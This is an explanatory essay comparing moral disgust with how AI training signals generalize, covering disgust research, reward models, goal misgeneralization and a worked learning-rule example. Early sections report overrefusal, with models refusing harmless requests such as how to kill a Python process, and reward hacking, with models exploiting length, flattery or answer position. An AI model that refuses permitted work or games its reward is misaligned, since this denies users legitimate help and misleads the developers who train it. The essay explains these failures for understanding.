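# Moral disgust as an analogy for how training signals generalize in AI agents

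## What is being compared when disgust is set beside a training signal?

Disgust is the revulsion people feel at things like rotten food, faeces and infected wounds. Most researchers who study it think it evolved because it protected people from disease. Yet people also report disgust at cheating, betrayal and broken taboos, which can't infect anyone. Someone may recoil from a swindler as they would from spoiled meat, and call both disgusting.

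Chatbots do something that looks similar. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, and some chatbots then also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. This is usually called overrefusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which is programmers' ordinary term for stopping a program. In an example from *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), a player asks how to kill someone in a mobile shooting game, and the model replies that an ethical AI cannot help to harm people.

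With both the swindler and the Python process, a reaction with a sensible purpose has become attached to something outside that purpose. The question is whether the history of disgust helps predict when this happens in AI systems, how far it goes and how hard it is to undo. The comparison appears to have no single founding paper. Its parts come from psychology, neuroscience and machine learning, and joining them is an inference that goes beyond the findings of any one field.

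### Disgust as a defence against infection

Pathogen disgust is the revulsion that keeps people away from likely sources of infection. Moral disgust is the disgust people feel, or say they feel, at wrongdoing that carries no risk of infection. A common questionnaire covers both. In the version used in *The evolution of disgust for pathogen detection and avoidance* (Hlay, Albert and colleagues, 2021), people rate "stepping on dog poop" and "stealing from a neighbor" from 0 (not at all disgusting) to 6 (extremely disgusting). A high score for the theft shows that people will call it disgusting, but psychologists disagree about whether they feel the same emotion in both cases. On the best-known account, which *Temporal Dynamics of Disgust and Morality* summarises, an emotion that first protected people from eating harmful things came to respond to moral wrongs as well. That would be a case of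 co-option, the use of an existing trait for something other than what it first evolved to do.

Disgust's role in avoiding infection is more settled. The body's immune system starts work only once a germ has got in, and the fever and inflammation that follow use up energy and can leave a person unable to do much else for days. *Protective but Costly* contrasts this with the behavioural immune system, the set of psychological defences that help people avoid infection. Disgust is the main emotion in this system.

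This kind of disgust is more than a dislike of bad tastes. Tolchinsky, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance* that rats without a cerebral cortex still prefer sugar to bitter quinine, so a simple reflex low in the brain is enough for distaste. Disgust can start from a sight, a smell, a slimy texture, another person's grimace or a news report about an epidemic, before any contact with a germ. Reacting this early is useful, but it means relying on cues that can mislead.

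Some of the errors are worth making. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of a noise that may come from a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and staying when there is a lion means a loss of 10,000. If flight always succeeds, the expected loss from staying is the probability of a lion multiplied by 10,000, so fleeing is better whenever that probability is above 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms but still normal. That figure holds only for the faintest noise worth fleeing from. Louder noises more often come from a real lion, so the share of false alarms across all flights will be lower.

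The same calculation applies to doubtful meat. Suppose an infection does as much harm as losing two hundred meals. A person is then better off throwing away any meal with more than a one in two hundred chance of causing an infection, though this will waste a lot of good food. The easier it is to tell safe meat from unsafe meat, the less good food the person has to waste for the same level of safety.

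So the theory predicts that harmless things will sometimes set off disgust, much as harmless foods set off allergies. *Pathogen Threat and In-group Cooperation* lists old age, obesity, facial birthmarks and disabilities among the cues that researchers have linked to the system. Much of that evidence consists of what people say about photographs and imagined encounters. LoBue, Kim and colleagues (2022) observed what people did in *Behavioral avoidance of contagious and non-contagious adults*, and the results were less clear. Students watched what they believed was a live video of two women at two desks, then went into the room and chose a desk. In the first experiment, 80 per cent avoided the desk of a woman who had been coughing and blowing her nose. When she had an orthopaedic boot and crutches instead, 70 per cent avoided her desk, compared with 37 per cent when she looked well.

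Avoiding the injured woman's desk looks like a clear false alarm, since a broken leg is not contagious, but the students may have left the desk free in case she came back and needed it. The result also did not hold up in a later experiment, where 61 per cent avoided the injured woman's desk, 65 per cent the healthy woman's and 88 per cent the coughing woman's. The COVID-19 pandemic cut that experiment short and left it with too few participants to rule out a modest effect. People do avoid the visibly sick, but the extension of that avoidance to harmless conditions is still more a prediction than an established fact.

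Disgust also doesn't track danger very closely. Hlay and colleagues surveyed 361 people before the pandemic and found stronger pathogen disgust among those who saw more infection around them. In a second survey, of 821 people in April 2020, that link was no longer statistically significant, and if anything, people in places with more COVID-19 cases reported slightly less pathogen disgust.

### How developers train a language model

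A chatbot's reactions come from a language model, a large network of numbers, called weights, that takes in text and produces more text. Training adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes training in stages.

Pretraining comes first and takes weeks or months. The model predicts what comes next in billions or trillions of examples of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights so that each prediction would have been slightly better. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe or a contract but has not yet been trained to answer or refuse questions.

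Developers then use fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. They might show it several thousand questions with good answers, including refusals of dangerous questions, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The details of the examples can matter a good deal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models that learned from refusals that began with a stock apology with models that learned only from the reasons for refusing. The apology was one cause of false refusals, apparently because it encourages a model to rely on superficial cues.

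In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own answers, something gives each a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics or programming, a simple program can supply the reward, for instance by running a test on the code. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, distinguishes this from training against a learned judge, which developers use for matters of taste. Politeness and harmlessness have no single correct answer that a program could check, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores another model's outputs.

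The standard method, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also describe, gives every answer a score r and treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of what people will choose:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The reward model predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores, and predicts that about 73 per cent of people will choose an answer that leads by one point. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. It can then score answers that no one has read, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

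A training signal here means any score, label or example that developers use to change an AI model's behaviour. These signals are all stand-ins for what the developers want, and training on them can go wrong in two different ways.

In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Wang and colleagues describe how this usually develops. Early in training, answers that score well really are better. Under stronger pressure to score well, the model moves towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where length, flattery or a confident tone can earn points on their own. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

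Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the scoring has no flaw. A model learns a wrong goal that fits the training cases, and keeps it when the cases change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. During training the coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran skilfully past the obstacles to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Such skill is part of the definition in Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which counts a case only if the model is capable of doing what its developers wanted. This excludes a model that is simply lost in a new situation. A language model can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right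 answer in the training questions was always option A, and the model learned to rely on position.

Some writers use "reward hacking" and "goal misgeneralization" almost interchangeably, but the first calls for a better score and the second for more varied training cases. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a flawed specification and a misgeneralized goal can also occur together. The refused Python question could be an example of either problem. The reward model may have wrongly given points for refusing anything with "kill" in it, or every score may have been right but nearly every training request with that word happened to be harmful. The refusal looks the same in both cases, and only the training data could show which one occurred.

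### Evolution, a lifetime and a training run

Disgust develops on two timescales that are easily confused. Over many generations, evolution changes the genes that shape people's brains at birth, including which smells will revolt them, but it doesn't adjust what a particular person thinks. Each person then learns, over one lifetime, which foods, places and perhaps people to associate with that revulsion. Training a model differs from both, because a developer changes the weights directly, using a signal that somebody chose.

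People who compare AI with human nature often say that natural selection shaped the brain as a training algorithm shapes a model. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead matches evolution with the engineers, the genome with the code they write, a person's lifetime of learning with the training run, and the adult with the trained model. The two comparisons apply to disgust as follows.

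| In AI training | If evolution is the counterpart | If a lifetime is the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and their code | Nobody | Evolution and the genome |
| The training run | Natural selection over many generations | One person's learning |
| The training signal | Survival and reproduction | Innate reactions, including pathogen disgust |
| The weights | Genes | Connections in one brain |
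| The trained model | The brain people are born with, including its capacity for disgust | What a particular adult finds disgusting |

Disgust is a product of training if evolution is the trainer, but part of the training signal if the training run is a person's lifetime. On the evolutionary reading, disgust at a swindler is an old emotion that natural selection put to a new use, which might not be an error at all. On the lifetime reading, people learn as they grow up to connect cheating with a reaction that was there for other reasons. Only the lifetime reading has a learner picking up a link that its signal was not built to teach, so it is closer to the refused Python question. Which comparison is better remains in dispute.

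Even the lifetime reading fits today's chatbots only loosely. An Asterisk essay on Byrnes's work describes the brain as a learner with a mostly fixed teacher inside it, made up of older structures, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, that send out a large variety of innate signals. The essay compares these signals to the reward functions of AI, but adds that developers do not train language models this way. A reward model also has no obvious counterpart in this account of the brain, since it is learned from people's judgements before it is used in training.

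### Three claims to test

The analogy is too vague to be right or wrong as a single idea. It contains at least three claims: that the training signal attaches to the wrong thing, that it spreads to other cases, and that it becomes entrenched. One can be true without the others. For example, if a model refused the Python question but no other harmless request, and a handful of corrected examples fixed the problem, only the first claim would be true of that model.

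The claim about attachment is that signals come to govern unintended targets, which are features that come to trigger a trained reaction although nobody meant the signal to concern them. Evolution has no intentions, so for disgust an unintended target is anything that triggers the reaction but isn't part of the reason it evolved. To show attachment in a model, researchers have to separate the feature from the intended target, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.

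The claim about spread concerns generalization, in which a learned response carries over to cases unlike those it was learned on. Developers want a good deal of this, because a model that refused only the exact requests in its training data would be useless. The analogy adds that a response may spread much further than its purpose warrants, and into kinds of behaviour that the training didn't cover.

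Entrenchment is the persistence of a learned reaction after the conditions that produced it have gone. A person may still gag at a food years after the one bad meal that caused the reaction. People keep learning every day, so a reaction that lasts for years has survived many chances to fade. A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so the test for a model has to be stricter. If a chatbot still refuses the Python question a year later, that is evidence of entrenchment only if its developers tried in the meantime to train the refusal away.

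## How did disgust come to be felt at moral wrongs, and how sure is that?

The idea that disgust spread from spoiled meat to moral wrongs combines several claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. Some wrongs do disgust people, especially those involving sex, food or the body. The evidence that feeling disgusted makes people judge wrongdoers more harshly once looked strong, but much of it has not held up. It is even harder to establish whether evolution adapted disgust, a defence against infection, to respond to moral wrongs as well, and researchers have more theories about this than ways to test them.

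### Rival accounts of the link

The psychologists Paul Rozin, Jonathan Haidt and Clark McCauley trace disgust to the rejection of bad tastes. Newborn babies gape at bitter tastes, as rats do, and gaping helps to get rid of what may be poison. On their account, disgust grew out of this response and came to protect people from infection as well. It then spread to corpses, wounds and other reminders that humans are animals, to contact with strangers, and eventually to immoral behaviour. Inbar and Pizarro, in *Pollution and Purity in Moral and Political Judgment*, quote Rozin and colleagues' description of this spread as "an opportunistic accretion of new domains of elicitors" (things that set off an emotion).

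Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues, in *Disgust*, object that part of this reasoning is circular. If urinating is disgusting because it reminds people that they are animals, then breathing and sleeping should be disgusting too. The only way to tell which behaviours count as reminders is to see which ones disgust people, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Many other species also avoid corpses, presumably because of germs and not to protect their dignity.

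In *Yuck!* (2011), Daniel Kelly argues more explicitly that disgust was co-opted, both for moral judgements and for attitudes to other groups. As Inbar and Pizarro summarise his argument, disgust suited these new uses because it produces a strong urge to reject things and because people partly learn what to be disgusted by, so it can acquire new targets.

Inbar and Pizarro doubt that these features are unique to disgust. People and other animals also recoil from extreme heat, loud noises and predators. Those reactions are older than disgust and attach easily to new things, whereas disgust usually has a fairly short list of triggers. Their own explanation ties moral disgust more closely to infection. Strangers and people with unusual habits involving food, cleanliness or sex may carry unfamiliar diseases. Disgust at them would still serve its original purpose of guarding against disease, but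 with many false alarms. If that is right, people should feel moral disgust mainly at wrongs that suggest contagion.

Tybur and colleagues instead argue that moral disgust has its own function. On their account, people benefit from condemning rule-breakers together, and expressing disgust shows others whom they are ready to condemn. They therefore think moral disgust serves the interests of the person who expresses it, whereas Rozin and colleagues think it protects the social order.

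The same paper also describes how ordinary disgust could influence morality without a special moral form of the emotion. People look for behaviour to condemn, and acts that already disgust them for reasons of infection or sex are easy targets. A community might therefore forbid a sexual practice because many members find it revolting, even if none of them feels disgust at fraud.

Some psychologists doubt that there is much to explain. Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015), in *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, think the link is largely coincidence and loose speech. In their view, some immoral acts would be disgusting even if they weren't immoral, because violence often involves blood and forbidden sex involves bodily fluids. People call other immoral acts disgusting much as they say "that stinks". Kupfer (2017), in *A reputation management and signalling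 account of moral disgust and moral contagion*, agrees with Tybur and colleagues that expressing disgust is a signal, but argues that people can send it without feeling disgust.

### What people feel when someone cheats

The best-known evidence that unfairness itself disgusts people comes from a 2009 experiment by Chapman and colleagues, which Inbar and Pizarro describe. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The participants didn't know that the proposer was a computer program, which sometimes offered them $1 and kept $9. They reported disgust at these offers, and the muscle that raises the upper lip and wrinkles the nose became more active. The more disgusted they were, the more likely they were to refuse. In a later study by Cannon and colleagues, the same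 muscle responded when people read about someone cheating at cards.

Disgust at an unfair offer would be a very clear case of moral disgust, because the offer can't infect anyone. But a wrinkled nose may not mean that someone feels disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, mention Royzman and Kurzban's objection that such faces may be deliberate signals of disapproval.

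Piazza, Landy and colleagues add in *What Disgust Does and Does Not Do for Moral Cognition* that observers often read the standard disgust face as anger. Researchers call another expression the "sick face". It has a dropped jaw and tightened eyelids, as if the person were about to vomit. In one study, observers tended to pick the sick face as the likely reaction to spoiled milk or a dirty toilet. For stealing, bullying and unfairness they picked the standard face, and almost never the sick one. The study measured which faces people expect others to make, which may differ from the faces people actually make.

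The word "disgust" is also ambiguous. Piazza and colleagues describe research in which it reminded people of cheating and lying, much as "anger" did, while "grossed out" reminded them of blood, vomit and corpses. People who gave theft a high score on the questionnaire that Hlay and colleagues used may therefore have been reporting outrage. In another study, people reported no nausea, gagging or loss of appetite at wrongs that had nothing to do with germs.

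Kayyal and colleagues tried to separate disgust from anger. They gave 400 people one short story each, from a set of forty, and asked how immoral the main character's action was and how strongly they felt each of five emotions. Immorality ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with anger and 0.46 with disgust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because the two emotions often occurred together, the researchers then held each one constant while examining the other. The correlation fell to 0.36 for anger with disgust held constant, and to 0.22 for disgust with anger held constant. Anger was more closely related to what people thought immoral, but disgust was still somewhat related to it independently of anger.

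In a second study, 90 students read 22 stories and chose one word for their reaction to each. The researchers scored disgust from 0 to 7, counting it as 0 when a student chose another word. Stories with a possible source of infection averaged 1.9, and the others, including clearly immoral ones, averaged 0.2. The paper reports that students chose "disgusted" 81 per cent of the time for the infection stories and 8 per cent for the others. The 81 per cent looks too high, since the paper also states that a majority chose disgust for only five stories. The gap is still large, but allowing only one word probably widened it, because a student who felt both angry and disgusted at a theft could report only one.

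*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), a meta-analysis pooling the results of many studies, reached a more favourable conclusion. Across 78 studies with 10,617 participants, moral violations raised disgust by 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. (A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another.) The effect did not differ noticeably whether researchers measured disgust through questionnaires, facial muscles and other bodily responses, or behaviour such as washing. That counts against moral disgust being only a way of speaking. But the meta-analysis left out unpublished work, and results varied enormously between studies. In the eight studies from Asian countries, the average effect was 0.19 and not statistically significant.

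How closely moral disgust resembles physical disgust also depends on the kind of wrong. Psychologists often use the term "purity violations" for acts that seem to degrade the body or soul, such as incest or eating a dead pet. Hawkins, Ypsilanti and Examilioti (2025), in *Determining neurophysiological responses to physical and moral disgust elicitors*, reviewed 44 studies that measured responses such as muscle activity, heart rate and brain activity. They concluded that reactions to bodily purity violations are close to ordinary disgust, while reactions to other social wrongs may be more like anger or fear. The textbook chapter *Disgust* describes an experiment in which recordings meant to cause moral disgust raised people's heart rate and recordings meant to cause physical disgust did not.

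However, purity is an awkward category. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) found about nine meanings of the word in published research, from respecting God to not eating gross things. Many purity stories also contain something that would disgust people even if nobody had done anything wrong. In one, a man searches through rubbish for women's discarded underwear, and the rubbish could disgust readers even without the sexual offence.

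People's reluctance to handle a murderer's jumper or a Nazi armband may come more from worry about their reputation than from fear that wickedness can contaminate them like a germ. Kupfer asked people whether they would rather wear a Nazi armband over their clothes or underneath, against the skin. Fear of contamination should make them prefer it over their clothes, but they preferred it underneath, and more strongly when they had an audience. Participants also said that they worried about their reputation, and showed little concern about contamination.

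Kupfer's later experiments suggest why people might then speak of disgust. Observers took anger as a sign that someone's own interests had suffered, and disgust as a sign of moral principle. Participants were more likely to choose an expression of disgust when they wanted to show moral concern. They may still have felt disgust, since a person can feel an emotion and also find it useful to show. But because people have this other reason to express disgust, their words and facial expressions are weak evidence that they feel it.

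### Whether disgust makes people judge more harshly

The idea that disgust changes moral judgements owes much to a 2005 experiment by Wheatley and Haidt. They hypnotised people to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read an ordinary word ("take" for some, "often" for others). Participants then read short stories about wrongdoing, half of which contained their word, and rated the same behaviour as more immoral when the word appeared. The word had no bearing on how bad the behaviour was, so the disgust seemed to have caused the harsher ratings.

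Other researchers made people feel disgust with a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk or a scene from the film *Trainspotting* of a man searching a revolting toilet. Many of them also found harsher judgements, though sometimes only in people who pay close attention to their own bodies. Some studies found no effect. David and Olatunji trained people, without hypnosis, to associate the word "part" with disgust, but including the word in stories made no difference to how people rated them.

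Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 experiments that tested whether people judge an act more harshly when they feel disgust unrelated to it. Their full collection, with one further study, had 5,102 participants. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if disgust had no effect.

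Even this small figure may be too high. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that researchers and journals had favoured positive results. Small experiments are imprecise, so some should overestimate an effect and others underestimate it, but too many of the small published ones had large positive results. Landy and Goodwin used a standard correction that estimates which studies are missing and fills them in. It added ten studies, and the effect fell to −0.01, plus or minus roughly 0.11.

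This correction can mislead, because small experiments may have larger effects for other reasons, such as stronger ways of causing disgust. But the near-zero average of the unpublished experiments doesn't depend on the correction. Many of the positive results may also overstate the effect of disgust. Someone who has to work at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and that annoyance, rather than disgust, could make them judge others severely.

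Tastes and smells had the largest effects in Landy and Goodwin's analysis. In one such experiment, by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, 57 people drank a bitter herbal mixture, fruit punch or water. They then judged six characters, including a politician who takes bribes and a man who cooks and eats his dead dog. Those who had the bitter drink were 1.09 standard deviations harsher than those who had water, and 1.22 harsher than those who had punch.

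In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with a total of 1,137 participants. The pooled effects were all smaller than the originals, some went in the opposite direction, and all were compatible with zero. One analysis found harsher judgements after the bitter drink than after water, but no such difference between the bitter drink and punch. If disgust were responsible, the bitter drink should have differed from both.

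The replication makes an effect close to the original size very unlikely, but it can't rule out a tiny one. With about 380 people per drink, the margin of error on each comparison is at least 0.14 standard deviations. A two-group experiment would need about 2,600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.11 standard deviations.

The newer meta-analysis by Salvo and colleagues is only weak evidence that disgust causes harsher moral judgement. Across 101 studies, more disgust went with harsher moral judgements and attitudes, by 0.40 standard deviations. But 49 of those studies only measured correlation, which can't show that disgust is the cause, and all 101 were published. For disgust that people felt at the time, rather than a general tendency to feel it, the figure was 0.30. In the eight studies where the disgust was not directed at anyone and people judged others,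 it was −0.03, almost the same as Landy and Goodwin's corrected estimate.

When both the disgust and the judgement were about other people, the effect was much larger, at 0.68. The four experiments in *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* fit this pattern, since participants judged people with disgusting habits to be less moral. Their disgust might have affected their judgement, or they might have thought that someone with such habits is inconsiderate, which they could conclude without feeling any nausea.

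Disgust may not be special in making moral judgements harsher. Piazza and colleagues describe an experiment in which fear, grief and excitement did so by about as much as disgust. Fast music had a similar effect compared with slow music. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), people made moral judgements with a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water, and the ice water produced the harshest judgements. In a second experiment, people with a hand in the vomit recommended harsher punishment for purity violations than for other wrongs, so disgust may have a narrower effect on judgements about purity.

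Studies of personality have the same problem. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a modest correlation of 0.23 between being easily disgusted and judging others harshly. But Landy and Piazza, in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, found that people who are more sensitive to many feelings, including anger and anxiety, tend to make more extreme judgements of many kinds. Easily disgusted people also judged paintings and other people's intelligence more negatively.

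The most interesting evidence on the other side comes from experiments that reduced disgust. Tracy, Steckler and Heltzel (2019), in *The physiological basis of psychological disgust and moral judgments*, gave people ginger, which reduces nausea. It made them less disgusted by things like bodily fluids and made some of their moral judgements less severe. Unlike a filthy desk, ginger gives people no reason to resent the experimenter. *Moral Offense or Stomachache*, an essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, relates the findings to acts that disgust people but harm no one. The ginger studies are therefore better evidence that nausea affects views of harmless taboo acts than of fraud.

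### Whether evolution repurposed the infection defence

Even if nausea influences some moral judgements, the connection may not have evolved. Each person could instead learn it while growing up.

Brain scans show that the insula, a region deep inside the brain, is involved in both physical and moral disgust, but this evidence is limited because some of the experiments mixed the two. In one study of moral indignation, cited by Inbar and Pizarro, participants imagined taking their mother to a restaurant where she saw a dead cockroach. Hawkins and colleagues mention a less direct connection, which is that hungry people show less disgust at revolting pictures and also condemn wrongdoing less. This suggests that the two reactions share some causes, but those shared causes could come from either evolution or learning.

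The ages at which children begin to feel disgust are compatible with moral disgust being learned. Kupfer cites a study in which disgust at things like bodily waste appeared from about age two, and disgust at social and moral wrongs from about seven. Adults could teach the connection in those five years, although an evolved reaction can also appear late. Salvo and colleagues suggest that disgust is a convenient way to teach rules because it is easy to arouse. Differences in upbringing could also explain the weaker results from Asian countries, but so could different customs about showing emotion.

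A better test is whether moral disgust is well designed for a moral job. Biologists look for this fit between form and function when they decide whether a trait is an adaptation. Pathogen disgust has this fit. Nausea stops people from swallowing something dangerous, and the urge to withdraw keeps them from touching it. Neither helps much against a swindler, but a curled lip could signal to others that the swindler deserves punishment.

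That supports the idea that moral disgust is a signal, but it doesn't show whether people also feel the disgust, so we can't use it to choose between Tybur and colleagues' account and Kupfer's. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that the whole infection response moved into morality. If it had, people should feel at least somewhat sick when they see someone cheat, and Piazza and colleagues knew of no convincing evidence that they do. The closest they found was a study in which people consumed less after exposure to moral violations such as incest and theft.

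The infection-based account of Inbar and Pizarro therefore has the best support, at least for wrongs involving sex, food and bodies. It explains moral disgust as an old defence reacting too readily, without adding a new function. The idea that disgust was co-opted for morality in general is still a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiments that made it popular mostly tested a different question, whether a passing feeling of disgust can change a judgement.

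### What the comparison with AI needs from this history

The comparison with AI needs at least one real case of disgust spreading to something it did not evolve for. Disgust at purity violations is a modest one. Eating a dead pet is close to the dangers that disgust evolved to prevent, much as the refused Python question is close to the requests a chatbot learned to refuse. Disgust at a swindler would be a much bigger jump, from germs to the abstract idea of unfairness, but it is also the hardest to tell apart from anger.

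The failed experiments on moral judgement are less of a problem for the analogy with AI training. They tested whether a bad smell or a bitter drink affects what people think of an unrelated act. For disgust to become attached to moral wrongs, the act itself has to set off the reaction. That could happen even if disgust from another source never made anyone judge more harshly. But because the experiments failed, this research can't be used as proof that a reaction, once active, spills over into whatever decision comes next.

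The comparison also doesn't need evolution to have repurposed anything, since learning within a lifetime is a closer match to a training run. The comparison would be damaged more if Tybur and colleagues were right, because disgust at a swindler would then not be misplaced. If Kupfer is right, people who call a swindler disgusting may be choosing the most persuasive way to condemn him, and the infection response has not become attached to anything new. In either case, the comparison would have to rely on purity violations, or on evidence from learning research that a brain can connect a bodily reaction to an abstract idea.

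## How can a narrow signal become attached to an abstract target?

Genes can help build a nose that detects rotting meat and a nerve connecting it to the part of the brain that produces nausea. It is much harder to see how genes could make someone feel sick at a traitor, because people learn what a traitor is from stories, quarrels and experience, long after their genes have laid out the brain's basic wiring. If people do feel disgust at betrayal, something must connect the inherited reaction to the learned idea.

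### Why genes can't simply point to the idea

Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes probably can't directly detect learned ideas, because these don't form in fixed places in the brain. Nerves from the eye do arrive at places that genes can specify in advance, so genes could wire up a detector for cute faces. But even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person, and in people who are blind from birth, brain areas develop very different functions. A circuit that checked one fixed place for the idea of a person would probably miss it. Turner's other examples of thoughts that genes probably can't detect directly include the belief that someone is running a scam. An inborn disgust at swindlers would require a detector for that belief.

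Turner compares this to a problem in AI. Someone who wants to train a model to value trees can't write a program in advance that will find the idea of a tree inside the trained model, because nobody knows where or in what form the idea will develop.

The argument is easiest to make if the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out with no built-in ideas. Byrnes believes it does, and he describes the disagreement in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly accepts this view, but Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists, such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, to reject it. If they are right, evolution may have supplied part of the idea of a cheat, which leaves less to explain. Turner estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that genes have direct access to several thoughts of this kind.

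A comment on Turner's essay suggests that learning may start from an idea and connect it to a bodily reaction, so genes would not have to specify the idea. In its example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off evolutionarily old fear responses in the body, and newer parts of the brain learn to predict those responses.

### Byrnes's proposal

Byrnes develops a detailed account along these lines in the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). The account is a hypothesis about how several brain mechanisms might work together, not an experimental result.

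The account begins with innate detectors in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which respond to simple patterns in what a person sees, smells or tastes. One example in the online version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is a detector that responds to skittering spiders by making people tense and alert. It is crude, so it may respond to a centipede and miss a venomous spider that looks odd and keeps still. It also can't explain why people tense up when told that there is an unseen spider behind them.

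To explain that, Byrnes adds a learned predictor, a part of the brain that learns which situations go with a given signal and can then react before the signal arrives. Its context is whatever the person is perceiving or thinking, including learned ideas such as "spider" and "basement". Its output is a guess at how strong the innate reaction should be. Its supervisor is a signal from the innate system that gives the correct answer afterwards. When the guess is wrong, the predictor changes so that the same context produces a better guess next time. Eventually, just thinking of a spider produces a strong output, which can set off the reaction by itself.

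Genes then only have to specify where the supervisor's signal comes from and where the output goes. The predictor learns which parts of the context coincide with the signal, but it can pick out the wrong ones. Byrnes imagines someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. A predictor that learned from everything in the person's mind would begin to associate Taylor Swift with alarm.

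In Byrnes's solution, the spider draws the person's gaze and attention and drives out the daydream, so the predictor learns mostly about the spider. Byrnes also proposes that the brain can switch learning off when people only imagine or remember a spider. The predictor still produces an output, and they may still shudder, but the learning rate, which sets how much the predictor changes after each error, falls to zero or close to it.

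The timing of learning may explain why some goslings follow a boot or a box instead of their mother. Goslings follow whatever conspicuous object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is nearly always their mother. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector for mother-like objects trains a predictor during those hours, and that the predictor then permanently stops learning. A gosling would then follow a boot because the boot was there while the predictor was learning.

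The same essay shows how a reaction could become attached to an abstract category that no detector recognises. Suppose small children have an innate detector for adults that triggers fear unless their predictors signal comfort or safety. Parents cause no fear, because the child has learned to expect comfort from them. A new adult causes fear until friendly play teaches the child to expect fun. The child behaves as if it had an inborn fear of strangers, although its genes contain nothing that represents "stranger". Byrnes offers this as an exercise and doesn't insist that children work this way.

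He is very confident about the detectors and predictors, fairly confident about attention and the learning rate, and much less sure about the particular social instincts he builds from them. He mentions rotten food as a trigger for innate reactions, but does not extend his account to disgust at swindlers.

### A worked example

The simplest learned predictor adds up the contributions of the features it detects. Let x_i be 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and let w_i be the weight that the predictor gives to that feature. Its output is

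ŷ = Σ w_i x_i

After each experience, every weight changes by

Δw_i = η·g·(s − ŷ)·x_i

Here s is the supervisor's signal, so s − ŷ is the error in the guess. η is the learning rate, and g is 1 when learning is on and 0 when it is off. Engineers call this the delta rule, and psychologists use a very similar equation, the Rescorla–Wagner model, to describe how animals learn which events predict food or an electric shock. Byrnes's proposal doesn't depend on this exact formula.

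In a hypothetical village, the only foreign visitors are traders carrying rotten fish, so the villagers always meet the features "rotten smell" and "outsider" together. The smell triggers full disgust each time, so s = 1. With η = 0.25, learning switched on and both weights starting at 0, the first four meetings go as follows.

| Meeting | Output | Error | Each weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
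| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.46875 |

Both weights approach 0.5. An outsider who smells of nothing will then trigger half the full reaction, although only the smell ever caused the signal. More meetings of the same kind won't correct this, because the predictions for those cases are already almost perfect and leave almost no error to learn from.

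The result depends on the two features always appearing together. If every second experience involves bad fish but no trader, the weight for outsiders first rises to about a third, then falls towards 0, while the weight for the smell approaches 1. The result also depends on attention. If the villagers notice the traders only half as strongly as the smell (x = 0.5 for "outsider"), an outsider alone eventually triggers a fifth of the reaction instead of half.

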